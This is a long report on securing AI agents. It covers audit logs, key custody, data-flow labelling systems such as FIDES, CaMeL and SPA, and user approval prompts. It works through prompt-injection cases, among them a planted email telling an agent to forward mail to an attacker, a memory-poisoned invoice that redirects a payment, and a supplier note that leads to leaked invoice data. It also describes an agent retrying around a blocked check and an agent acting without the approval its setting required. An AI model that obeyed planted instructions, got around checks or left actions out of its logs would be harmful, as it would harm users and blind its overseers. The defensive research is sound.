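None of these techniques reveals an action missing from the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore separates integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries, from completeness, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. An auditor can test completeness only by comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write.

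The operating system can supply such a record because every file access passes through its core, the kernel. Suppose the invoice agent writes a Python script and logs one action, "run script". The script opens twelve files, starts another program and uploads something. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which traces programs and files from inside the Linux kernel, identifies scripts, direct system calls and child processes as activity that an application's own trace can miss.

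*AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, to read an agent's network messages before they are encrypted and observe the system calls that follow. The messages give clues about what the agent was trying to do. Kernel tracing alone would show that process 4127 opened payroll.xlsx, but not that this happened during the invoice task.

An auditor needs to compare the two records in both directions, because a file access without an agent entry suggests an omission, and an agent entry without a matching file access suggests a failed or invented action. This comparison works only for actions that must pass through the system that keeps the second record. An email sent through a website does not appear in the logs of the company's mail gateway, so an auditor cannot use those logs to confirm that the agent sent no email.

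### Two systems and what they cost to run

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor needs five things from a record: the actions, their circumstances, enough detail to check whether a rule was followed, the chain of responsibility, and protection against changes. They grade that protection from 0 to 3. Level 0 has none, level 1 allows only additions, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that a third party can check. The scale does not cover who holds the signing key, so a company that holds its own key could reach level 3 and still be able to rewrite its records.

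Their evidence on logging comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis examines each call's arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Aegis recorded the agent that made each call and its session, but not the full chain of agents that had passed the task along.

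Nian and colleagues also tried to identify which agent was responsible when the logs were gone, using a statistical signal hidden in each agent's text. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text units correctly. With all the agents' identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22–24%, though still better than the alternatives tested. The signal may help to identify who wrote a passage, but it cannot show whether an agent opened a file or had permission to do so. Nian and colleagues built all the tools they tested and have not carried out a complete audit of a working system. Aegis is therefore good evidence that signed logging is fast enough, but much weaker evidence that auditors can settle real disputes with it.

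Zhang's *Right to History* is about agents on personal computers, where no company keeps a central log. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a verifiable history of what agents did on their hardware, and built a program called PunkGo to provide it. PunkGo checks whether an agent may take an action, records the action, and returns a receipt. A user can also require approval for certain actions, and PunkGo then logs both the request and the response.

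PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code, the root, remains. For the four-entry invoice log, the calculation is

root = Hash(Hash(h₁, h₂), Hash(h₃, h₄))

where h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the entries. To prove to the accountant that entry 4 is in the log, the user needs to show only entry 4, h₃ and the combined hash of the first two entries. The accountant can recalculate the root without seeing which files the agent read. For 10,000 entries, such a proof needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total.

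To test whether PunkGo detects tampering, Zhang recorded five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The new hash no longer matched the tree, and the proof failed. On a Windows 11 desktop, recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, far more than a personal agent is likely to need. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries. Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries because the software reloads every hash whenever it adds an entry.

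Two of Zhang's design choices limit which disputes the log can settle. First, PunkGo does not record attempts that it rejects for exceeding an agent's permissions, so if the invoice agent tries and fails to change a payroll file, the permanent log will not show the attempt. Second, agents run commands outside PunkGo and then report the results, which PunkGo stores without checking. If an agent does not report a command, the log has no entry for it, so for commands PunkGo does not meet Keita and Homan's standard of completeness by construction.

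The overhead figures are not directly comparable because Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds include a network request and a policy check, while PunkGo's time is mostly spent writing to disk. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, adding a signed entry took only about 24 microseconds. All three times are very short compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave agent actions unsigned.

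### What an entry should hold

An entry such as "10:05, invoice agent, send email" records a time, a name and an action but no recipient, so it cannot show whether the agent wrote to the right accountant. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that every relevant entry lacks, no number of other entries will show whether the agent followed the rule.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list the request, the authorisation, the inputs and outputs, the chain of delegation, the policy decision and links to earlier steps. Zhao and colleagues add an identifier that an auditor can use to match entries across different logs. For the invoice email, a useful entry might look like this:

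| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and position | 10:05:14, entry 4 |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, version 2.1, with the model's name |
| Person and task | The user's account; "total March's invoices and email the figure" |
| Action and arguments | Send email; recipient, subject, hash of the message |
| Source of the content | Entry 3, which used the files in entry 2 |
| Permission | Send one message to this address before 10:30 |
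| Approver | The user, at 10:04:50, for this recipient and message |
| Decision and result | Allowed; accepted by the mail server |
| Matching identifier | A code that also appears in the mail server's log |

The approver field should show whether approval came from a person, a rule the user set earlier, or a model reviewer, because "approved" alone doesn't distinguish between them. If a rule approved the action, the entry should name the rule and its version. For a model reviewer, it should record the model and the instructions it applied.

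Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem using invented records from a company that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, a permission server logged such an approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivered a message with the same recipient and hash. The agent's log matched both records. Because three separate systems wrote them, the records are strong evidence that the email complied with the policy.

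For another email, the agent's log contained a confirmation that the user had apparently clicked in the agent's chat window, but the permission server's log contained no approval. If that log was complete, the email broke the policy. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the only evidence of approval came from the software whose behaviour was in question, and that kind of approval was not valid under the policy. For a third email, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour and the agent's entry lacked the matching identifier, so no one could tell whether the email had broken the policy.

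A log also needs to record failed and blocked attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a routine message from a successful attempt to get around the check.

### Who holds the key and who can change the log

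A signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the entry. If the invoice agent holds the key, an attacker who takes over the agent can sign false entries. Keita and Homan therefore require that the party whose claims the record supports have no access to the key. K-Veritas sends a hash to an outside service, which returns a signature without seeing the files or messages.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the key in the operating system's kernel, which would sign each action. This would protect the key from an ordinary compromised agent and avoid the need for an outside service for every entry. A kernel key gives little protection against someone who controls the kernel, and the paper leaves performance tests for later.

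In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation signs with its own key. This suits an internal investigation, where the security team wants to know whether an employee or an agent changed a payment. It is less convincing when a client sues the company, because the company could sign a new version of the log. Having an outside service sign the log solves that problem, but a thief with the service's key could sign false records for all its customers. Such a service therefore has to replace its keys regularly and let others inspect its work.

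Microsoft's principles deny administrators special access to an agent, but an administrator normally controls the disk that holds the agent's log. Zhang states that PunkGo does not protect against such a person, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. Keita and Homan describe another attack, in which someone alters the operating system to give the logging software false information. Signing does not help, because the software signs the false information.

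A company can reduce the risk by sending each entry, or at least its hash, to a system that a different person runs. The local administrator could still switch off logging or falsify new entries, but could no longer change old ones unnoticed. Security hardware could protect the key and help show that the logging software is genuine. Zhang, Keita and Homan, and Nguyen and Husain all suggest hardware protection as a later step, but none had built it.

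On a home computer, the user is usually also the administrator and could edit a local log. The user can still rely on the log for their own purposes, but it is poor evidence for convincing anyone else. If the user tells the accountant that the agent got the figure wrong, the mail provider's records and any anchored hashes will carry more weight than the log.

### The log as a store of sensitive data

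The details that make a log useful also make it a privacy risk. A complete log of the invoice task could include the user's request, the suppliers' names, the amounts and the accountant's address. After a year of such tasks, it might be the most revealing file on the computer. Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target and recommend encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the data is kept.

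Nguyen and Husain store a hash of each tool's arguments rather than the arguments themselves. An auditor who has the original email can hash it and compare the result with the log. Someone who steals only the log cannot read the email. But this works badly for short or predictable data. If the thief suspects that a total was between 8,000 and 9,000, a program can find it in moments by hashing every figure in that range. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, if the system stores the number separately from the log.

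An auditor also cannot learn anything from a hash without the original. If the log has only a hash of the recipient's address and the mail server has deleted its copy of the message, nobody can read where the email went. A sensible compromise is to encrypt the recipient's address, let authorised auditors decrypt it, and store only a hash of the attachment.

A log can reveal sensitive information even if it leaves out the contents of messages. It could show, for example, that a user's agent contacted a divorce lawyer three times in a week. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their log may expose relationships and communication patterns in this way.

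Deleting old data can break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating its links from hashes of the contents and keeping the contents in separate encrypted columns. When the retention period ends, the system clears those columns but keeps the rows, marks them as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still passes its checks, and an auditor can still see that a decision was made and what its outcome was. Zhang proposes destroying encryption keys for much the same result, but had not yet added this to PunkGo.

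How long the system keeps records also limits which disputes the log can settle. If the system clears the contents after six months and the tax authority questions the March figure two years later, the log may prove that the agent sent an email but not what was in it. Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy techniques can preserve enough detail for an audit.

### What a perfect log cannot show

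A complete, signed and anchored log can show that the user's account approved the email at 10:04:50, but it does not prove that the user read the address, understood the plan or was even at the keyboard. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person intended a particular effect. Cryptography can prove the signing, but they argue that more cryptography cannot prove intent.

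The gap between what a person approves and what the software does is larger for agents than for ordinary programs. Someone who clicks "send" in a mail program has normally seen the recipient and the text, but approving "total the invoices and email the figure" means approving a goal and letting the model choose the steps. Asking again before an important step narrows the gap because the approval then covers a specific message, although it cannot show how carefully the person read that message.

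Assigning blame is harder still. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that analyses signed messages between agents after a failure. It cites a test in which the best existing methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time. Accuracy is low partly because many methods look for a single culprit.

For example, two agents might each send the accountant the same wrong total. Either email would have been enough to cause the error, so removing one would have changed nothing. Du and Chen grade responsibility as

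ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is the smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome, and W is the set of other messages held fixed in the test. In this example X contains both emails and W is empty, so each agent gets a grade of one half. The grades measure how far each agent's conduct mattered and do not have to add up to one.

Audita separates this causal question from whether an agent had a duty and broke it, because an agent can cause an error without doing anything wrong. For example, a malicious agent could follow the rule "send the wrong total whenever the address helper replies". The helper's honest reply would then be a cause of the error. Du and Chen's guarantees also assume that nobody has stolen a key, that investigators can rerun the system exactly, and that the agents influenced one another only through recorded messages. An exact rerun is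 usually impossible with a model hosted by another company, so the result becomes a statistical estimate. The record would also miss any instruction that someone gave by telephone.

Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for people and courts to consider. In the invoice case, the log might show that the agent misread a draft as a final invoice, that the user approved the total without opening the files, and that the accountant filed it without checking it. Whether the accountant should have checked it depends on a contract or professional rule outside the log.

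## Matching data access to the data's own protection

If the invoice agent emails a medical letter to the accountant, a log can record the disclosure but cannot undo it. Protecting confidentiality therefore means limiting what an agent can read and where it can send what it has read. Windows mostly limits reading. Researchers have built systems that also limit sending, but these often block legitimate work.

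### Two readings of the principle

Petri's *Windows 11 Takes Its First Step Toward True Agentic Computing* summarises Microsoft's confidentiality goal as requiring agents to follow the same standards as human users when they use sensitive data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026) cites a similar view from a Cloud Security Alliance report, that agents need the same rigour and traceability as people. Microsoft's own text, however, compares agents with the data's rules rather than with people, requiring an agent to "meet or exceed" the standards of the data it consumes.

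The difference matters when an agent receives all of its user's rights to files, as apps with file system access do according to Microsoft's *Windows file system access and privacy*. Such an agent can't open anything the user couldn't, so it satisfies Petri's reading, but it can still fail Microsoft's.

One reason is that an agent can read a whole folder in seconds and keep all of it in view while it works. A person looking for March's invoices opens a few files and closes a hospital letter on seeing the letterhead. An agent can also combine files: invoices, bank statements and a calendar may together show that a business is about to close, even if no single file does. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

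Many agents also send what they read to a model on another company's servers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats this as a separate disclosure that needs its own permission, because the right to read a document need not include the right to transmit it. For example, an employee who is allowed to read a contract may well be forbidden to upload it.

Text in a file can mislead an agent. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* offers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or a planted instruction can make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request.

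Microsoft's wording also has a weakness, because it depends on data having a clear standard of protection. A document that a company has marked "do not forward" has one, but a medical letter in the Documents folder usually has only an access control list, which lets the user's account open the letter but doesn't specify who else should learn its contents. For most files on a home computer, someone still has to decide what "meet or exceed" requires.

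### Folder permissions in Windows

In the first public version of the agent workspace, turning on the experimental setting gave agents read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Users could revoke that access only by turning the whole feature off. The December 2025 test builds replaced this blanket access with a choice on each agent's settings page, and Windows now asks for consent by default. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) notes that the same page has separate permissions for the connectors to File Explorer and System Settings, so anyone restricting an agent should check those too.

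Each agent has its own setting, but that setting covers all six folders together and cannot be limited to particular files. Suppose a user wants an agent to add up the invoices in a Documents folder that also holds letters from a hospital. "Allow always" lets the agent open the letters at any time. "Ask every time" produces a prompt about the folders, so a user who agrees for the sake of the invoices also gives the agent access to the letters. "Never allow" protects the letters but stops the agent from adding up the invoices. Allowing access also lets the agent write to the folders, even though adding up invoices requires only reading.

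The setting also doesn't cover folders that are open to all logged-in users, such as the public user profiles. On a family computer, an agent could read whatever a relative had left in a public folder.

Microsoft's rule that an agent must never have more rights than its user doesn't help here. The user can open both the hospital letters and the public folders, so the rule allows the agent to open both. Least privilege usually requires giving the agent far fewer rights than the user has.

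A user can protect files better by rearranging them. Microsoft mentions that agents can receive access to specific shared folders, so the user could put the invoices in a separate folder and share only that one. Developers can set similar limits with Microsoft Execution Containers. Clubic gives the example of a coding agent that may work on a website's files but not see the user's personal documents. Windows can enforce such limits, but Exame notes that a company still has to decide, for example, whether a finance agent may combine customers' spreadsheets.

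Restricting an agent to a well-chosen folder solves only part of the problem, because if the folder holds twelve invoices, the agent can still email all twelve to the wrong person.

### Tracking data after the agent has read it

Information flow control restricts where data may go after a program has read it. The system labels each piece of data, gives the same label to anything made from it, and checks the label before anything leaves. This check determines whether the data may reach a particular recipient, which an access control list does not do because it only determines whether an account may open a file.

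The simplest version has two labels, public and private. The agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen so far during the task, has a label too. It starts as public and becomes private as soon as the agent reads something private. From then on, the agent may send email only to addresses the user has approved for private data. In this example, the user has approved the accountant's address but not the supplier's.

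| Step | Context label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's public price list | Public | Allowed |
| Email the supplier a question about a price | Public | Allowed |
| Read a March invoice | Private | Allowed |
| Email the supplier again | Private | Blocked |
| Email the total to the accountant | Private | Allowed |

The system blocks the second email to the supplier even if it contains only "thank you". Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so the system treats every part as having influenced it.

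Two labels are too crude for the folder with the hospital letters. If the agent reads a letter by mistake, its context is private, but the accountant's address is approved for private data, so the agent could pass on the diagnosis. A richer label lists the people who may read each item. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use labels of this kind. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, then

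readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. Suppose the user and the accountant may read the invoices, and the user and the doctor may read the letter. After the agent has read both, only the user may receive anything it writes. It can no longer send the total to the accountant, though it could have done so if it had never opened the letter. Narrow folder access therefore makes flow control less disruptive.

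The formula does not solve the aggregation problem. If the accountant may read each of 200 documents, the accountant may also read a profile compiled from all of them, even if the profile reveals far more than any single document. This is because the combined label is only as strict as the source labels together require.

Confidentiality labels limit who can receive data. Data can also carry an integrity label, which records whether they are trusted and so limits what they can make an agent do. An invoice from outside, for example, is untrusted, and a strict system won't let an agent take important actions once untrusted text has entered its context.

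### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025 brought these ideas to AI agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Because that email is labelled untrusted, FIDES blocks the agent from sending mail to an outside address while the email's text is in its context, even if nobody recognises the attack.

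If every untrusted email had this effect, the agent could do little. FIDES therefore hides such text from the model that plans the task. It stores an invoice in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model, which has no tools, extract an answer in a fixed format. In the invoice task, the quarantined model could return twelve numbers. A planted sentence might make it return a wrong number, but a number can't carry an instruction to forward the folder. If the planning model needs the full text, it can open the variable, but FIDES then restricts its later actions.

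CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes a stricter separation. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a quarantined model handles all untrusted data. Another layer tracks which values depend on which and checks the rules at each tool call. The privileged model never sees the invoices, so nothing in them can rewrite the program. However, the program can't adapt to what the agent finds, so CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "follow the instructions in the supplier's letter".

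Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks. With suitable rules enforced, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. Hiding data itself reduced task completion, since with enforcement switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner.

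FIDES leaves two gaps in confidentiality. The first is that its developers assume no attacker can observe the queries to the model, which means trusting the model's provider. FIDES therefore doesn't settle whether a confidential file may go to a cloud model at all. The second gap is in its usual rule for tools that send data. Kolluri and colleagues explain that the agent may send data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided to send it while its context was trusted. An agent that has read only trusted files could therefore email one of them to the wrong person by mistake. The rule stops attackers, but a designer who wants to "meet or exceed" the data's standards would have to check the recipients every time.

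Zhou and Zhang approach the cloud problem through the choice of plan. In their example, an agent can write a report by processing approved records locally, or by retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to a hosted analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the agent should look for a plan π that satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has granted. Trimming the permissions of the hosted plan would not help, because that plan really does need all of them. The excess comes from choosing it in the first place.

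In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that it had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. An agent gets this protection only if its developer builds it in, whereas Windows applies folder permissions to any agent that runs under its own account.

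### Summaries, memory and passwords

Windows normally gives a new file the permissions of the folder it is saved in, not those of the files it was made from. If an agent reads a restricted letter and saves a summary in a shared folder, everyone with access to that folder can read it. The agent has broken no access rule but has failed Microsoft's test. Under flow control, the summary would inherit the letter's label, but this helps only if the next program reads and obeys the label.

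Zhou and Zhang show how a restriction can get lost at such a handover. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system correctly records the content and the recipient. But it then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the summary to Bob, even though every component has worked as designed. Withdrawing permission has a similar limit, because closing a folder to an agent prevents further reading but doesn't remove the agent's earlier summaries and cached copies.

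An agent with a memory can carry data from one task into another. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent pays the attacker. The attack needs no hidden instruction in the invoice, because the agent follows the user's plan exactly and only the account number is wrong.

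Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each result with its label. On Tuesday, the planning model receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. It writes a complete plan, and the system checks the labels along every step before any tool runs. The invoice is still labelled untrusted, as it was on Monday, so the check can reject the payment. In a test with tasks spread over several requests, the agent retrieved the right stored item in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, compared with 95.4% without flow rules. Memory can therefore remain useful when it is labelled. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks in this test barely involved memory, so the test provides little evidence of how well SPA stops a delayed attack.

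Passwords and access tokens need stricter treatment than other data, because an agent that reads one gains new powers. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and the agent never sees them. In one, called SUDP, the user approves a description of an operation, and a custodian program carries out the agent's request only if it matches that description. For the invoice task, the custodian would hold the mailbox token and send one message to the accountant, so a planted instruction couldn't extract the token from the agent. This doesn't protect passwords that the user keeps in an ordinary file, such as passwords.txt in Documents.

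### Whether a flow suits its setting

To use labels, someone has to decide who should receive what, and the right answer often depends on why the data exist. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Labelling the diagnosis "private" doesn't distinguish between these recipients. A list of permitted readers does, but it leaves out the purpose of the access. An accountant may need a medical bill to claim a tax deduction, but doesn't need it to add up March's invoices.

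*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) provides good evidence that fixed rules about where agents may send data suit some users badly. It gives the example of a hypothetical product that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would block a traveller who books through a specialist agency, yet it would allow an agent to send the details of a traveller who never wants them shared. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. In the systems that use security labels, users could often label their own request but not outside data or tools, so the developer usually decided which data flows were appropriate. The study did not measure how often agents send data to the wrong place.

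An agent can also avoid some of these judgements by receiving less data. AirGapAgent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, limits the private data that reach a conversation. Under this approach, an agent booking a flight might receive the passport number but nothing from the medical folder. Some part of the system still has to select the relevant data, and some systems do this by predicting the user's choices.

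### Data-loss prevention in companies

Companies already use data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive content such as card numbers and blocks or reports attempts to move it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models*, Microsoft is extending the data-theft protection in its own product, Purview, to coding agents including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. A related feature in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, can detect and block sensitive data in a prompt. It does this before the agent processes the data, which addresses part of the problem FIDES leaves open. Microsoft offered the Foundry feature as a preview and planned to release the coding-agent controls as previews too.

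Data-loss prevention works on files that nobody has labelled, and a company can add it without rebuilding its agents. But it can miss sensitive information that has been reworded. A filter can recognise a sixteen-digit card number, but it may miss "the finance director will be in hospital for most of May", which an agent could easily write after reading a medical letter. For this reason, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) argue in *APPA* that content filters are a useful extra layer but can't replace rules about where data came from and where they may go. Flow control would restrict that sentence whatever its wording, provided the letter was labelled.

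### When strict rules block useful work

Many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information. Paying an invoice, for example, requires sending money to an account number that a stranger wrote down, which strict integrity rules forbid. Critics of flow control can therefore argue that it achieves security by preventing the work, and test results offer some support. Kolluri and colleagues report that early flow-control systems reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by up to 30%.

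The effect of flow rules on task completion is especially clear for SPA, because Girrens and Wang ran it with and without them. On AgentDojo, with the small model gpt-5.4-nano, the rules cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. SPA rejected about half of all plans, typically because untrusted output from one tool would have fed a more sensitive one. Successful attacks fell from four in 949 attempts (0.4%) to none. The rules added little protection here because writing the whole plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. But the attacks were mostly planted instructions, and a fixed plan would not stop a false account number like the one in the Monday invoice. AgentDojo is also dated, and Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their own tests because current leading models resist its attacks without any extra defence.

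Labels also tend to spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents, without using any AI model. Once an agent had seen sensitive data, everything it later produced or passed on counted as sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up labelled sensitive, which a rule might then block, but not how many tasks failed. This share was lower when agents could contact one another directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Adding agents also lowered it, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the team's size. Even the best arrangement left some restrictions that looked avoidable, and they conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels.

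Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reply that the usual comparison unfairly favours agents without flow control, because the tests let them take any action unsupervised, whereas real products make them ask the user before important ones. With flow control, an agent can skip asking when the labels show that an action is safe. The team therefore counted how many tasks an agent finished without asking anyone, and how many approvals it needed across all the tasks it completed. Their system, Prudentia, adds to FIDES a planner that is given the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

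| Design | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| No flow control, ask before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic flow control | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, flow control makes an agent more useful, but this argument holds only when the agent asks for approval for security reasons. The system can't tell from a label that the agent has picked the wrong one of two accountants the user trusts equally, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that people may still need to approve actions to catch such mistakes.

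Kravchenko and colleagues instead give a blocked agent a way to continue. In their system, APPA, an agent that needs to read an untrusted web page can start a temporary copy of itself. The copy reads the page, returns a few fields in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and shuts down. The main agent never sees the page. If an action still breaks a rule, an authorised person or program can approve that exact action once, without loosening the rules for later ones.

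APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the test and the model, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. In tests that simulated company work, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35% without the suggested ways around a block. These recovery steps therefore seem to account for the high completion rate more than the labels do. APPA also beat FIDES by a wide margin in those tests, but this is weaker evidence because Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves and its rules did not cover several of the tested company policies.

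*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's performance penalty will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible for plans that break a rule unnecessarily. But better models won't help with an invoice whose account number has to come from outside, because every plan must use that number, so someone has to declare it trustworthy.

In Prudentia, the user can endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry out that job too without asking. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent for confidentiality because, they argue, whether someone should release private data depends too much on the situation. When sending a message would break the rules, Prudentia instead prompts the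 user about that particular message.

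## Asking the user for approval

A prompt like Prudentia's protects the user only if the user reads it and understands what the agent is about to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for the user's approval before at least some actions. In per-action approval, the user allows or denies an action just before it happens. The user knows things that no access control list contains, such as which of two accountants should get the email. But every prompt takes the user's attention, so a designer has to decide which actions are worth asking about.

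### Which actions need a prompt

Existing products mostly decide whether to ask for approval by the form of the action. Claude Code originally asked before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that constant clicking led to approval fatigue. OpenAI's Codex runs commands inside a sandbox without asking and prompts the user when a command needs to reach outside it. Other tools look for dangerous patterns in the text of a command. Sandboxing can remove many prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code.

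It makes more sense to decide by the harm that a mistake could do. A designer can ask whether the user could undo the action, whether it affects anyone else, whether it moves money and whether it exposes sensitive data. For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Effect on others | Money or sensitive data | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the invoice folder | Nothing to undo | None | File names only | No prompt |
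| Save the total in a new file | Easily | None | Business figures | No prompt |
| Delete a duplicate invoice | Only from a backup | None | Business record | Move it to the Recycle Bin, or ask |
| Open a hospital letter | No | None yet | Medical data | Block or ask |
| Email the total | No | Accountant receives it | Business figures | Ask |
| Pay an overdue invoice | Rarely | Supplier receives money | Money | Ask, showing the account number |

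*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) points out that an agent cannot unread a secret. Reading a secret is often harder to reverse than deleting a file. The risk of letting an agent read the hospital letter is easy to misjudge, because reading a file changes nothing on the disk.

For shell commands, the text alone may not be enough to answer these questions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. What "clean" deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. In one of the paper's two example folders it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. The paper's system therefore runs each command in a container that it can roll back, and lists the effects before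 anything becomes permanent. Rolling back can undo changes to files but can't recall a sent email, so the container has no network access.

Users also need to know when a prompt will appear. Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot and found that Claude sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft because it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is easy to delete, so skipping the prompt was reasonable by the four tests above, but the setting's name was misleading.

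### What the prompt shows

Some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Others show the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most people can't. Even a full description of the action may leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary.

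Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
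| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence saved about five seconds and seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but the study was too small to be sure of the reduction. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, the consequence statement made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

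Even with the best design, users approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. A user who sees only one unsafe request in several hundred would probably do worse. Detailed prompts also take time. At 33 seconds each, the fifteen approvals that Microsoft's wording literally requires for the invoice task would take more than eight minutes, which may be longer than adding up the invoices by hand. A designer can therefore use detailed prompts only for a few important actions, such as sending the invoice email.

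| Part of the prompt | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
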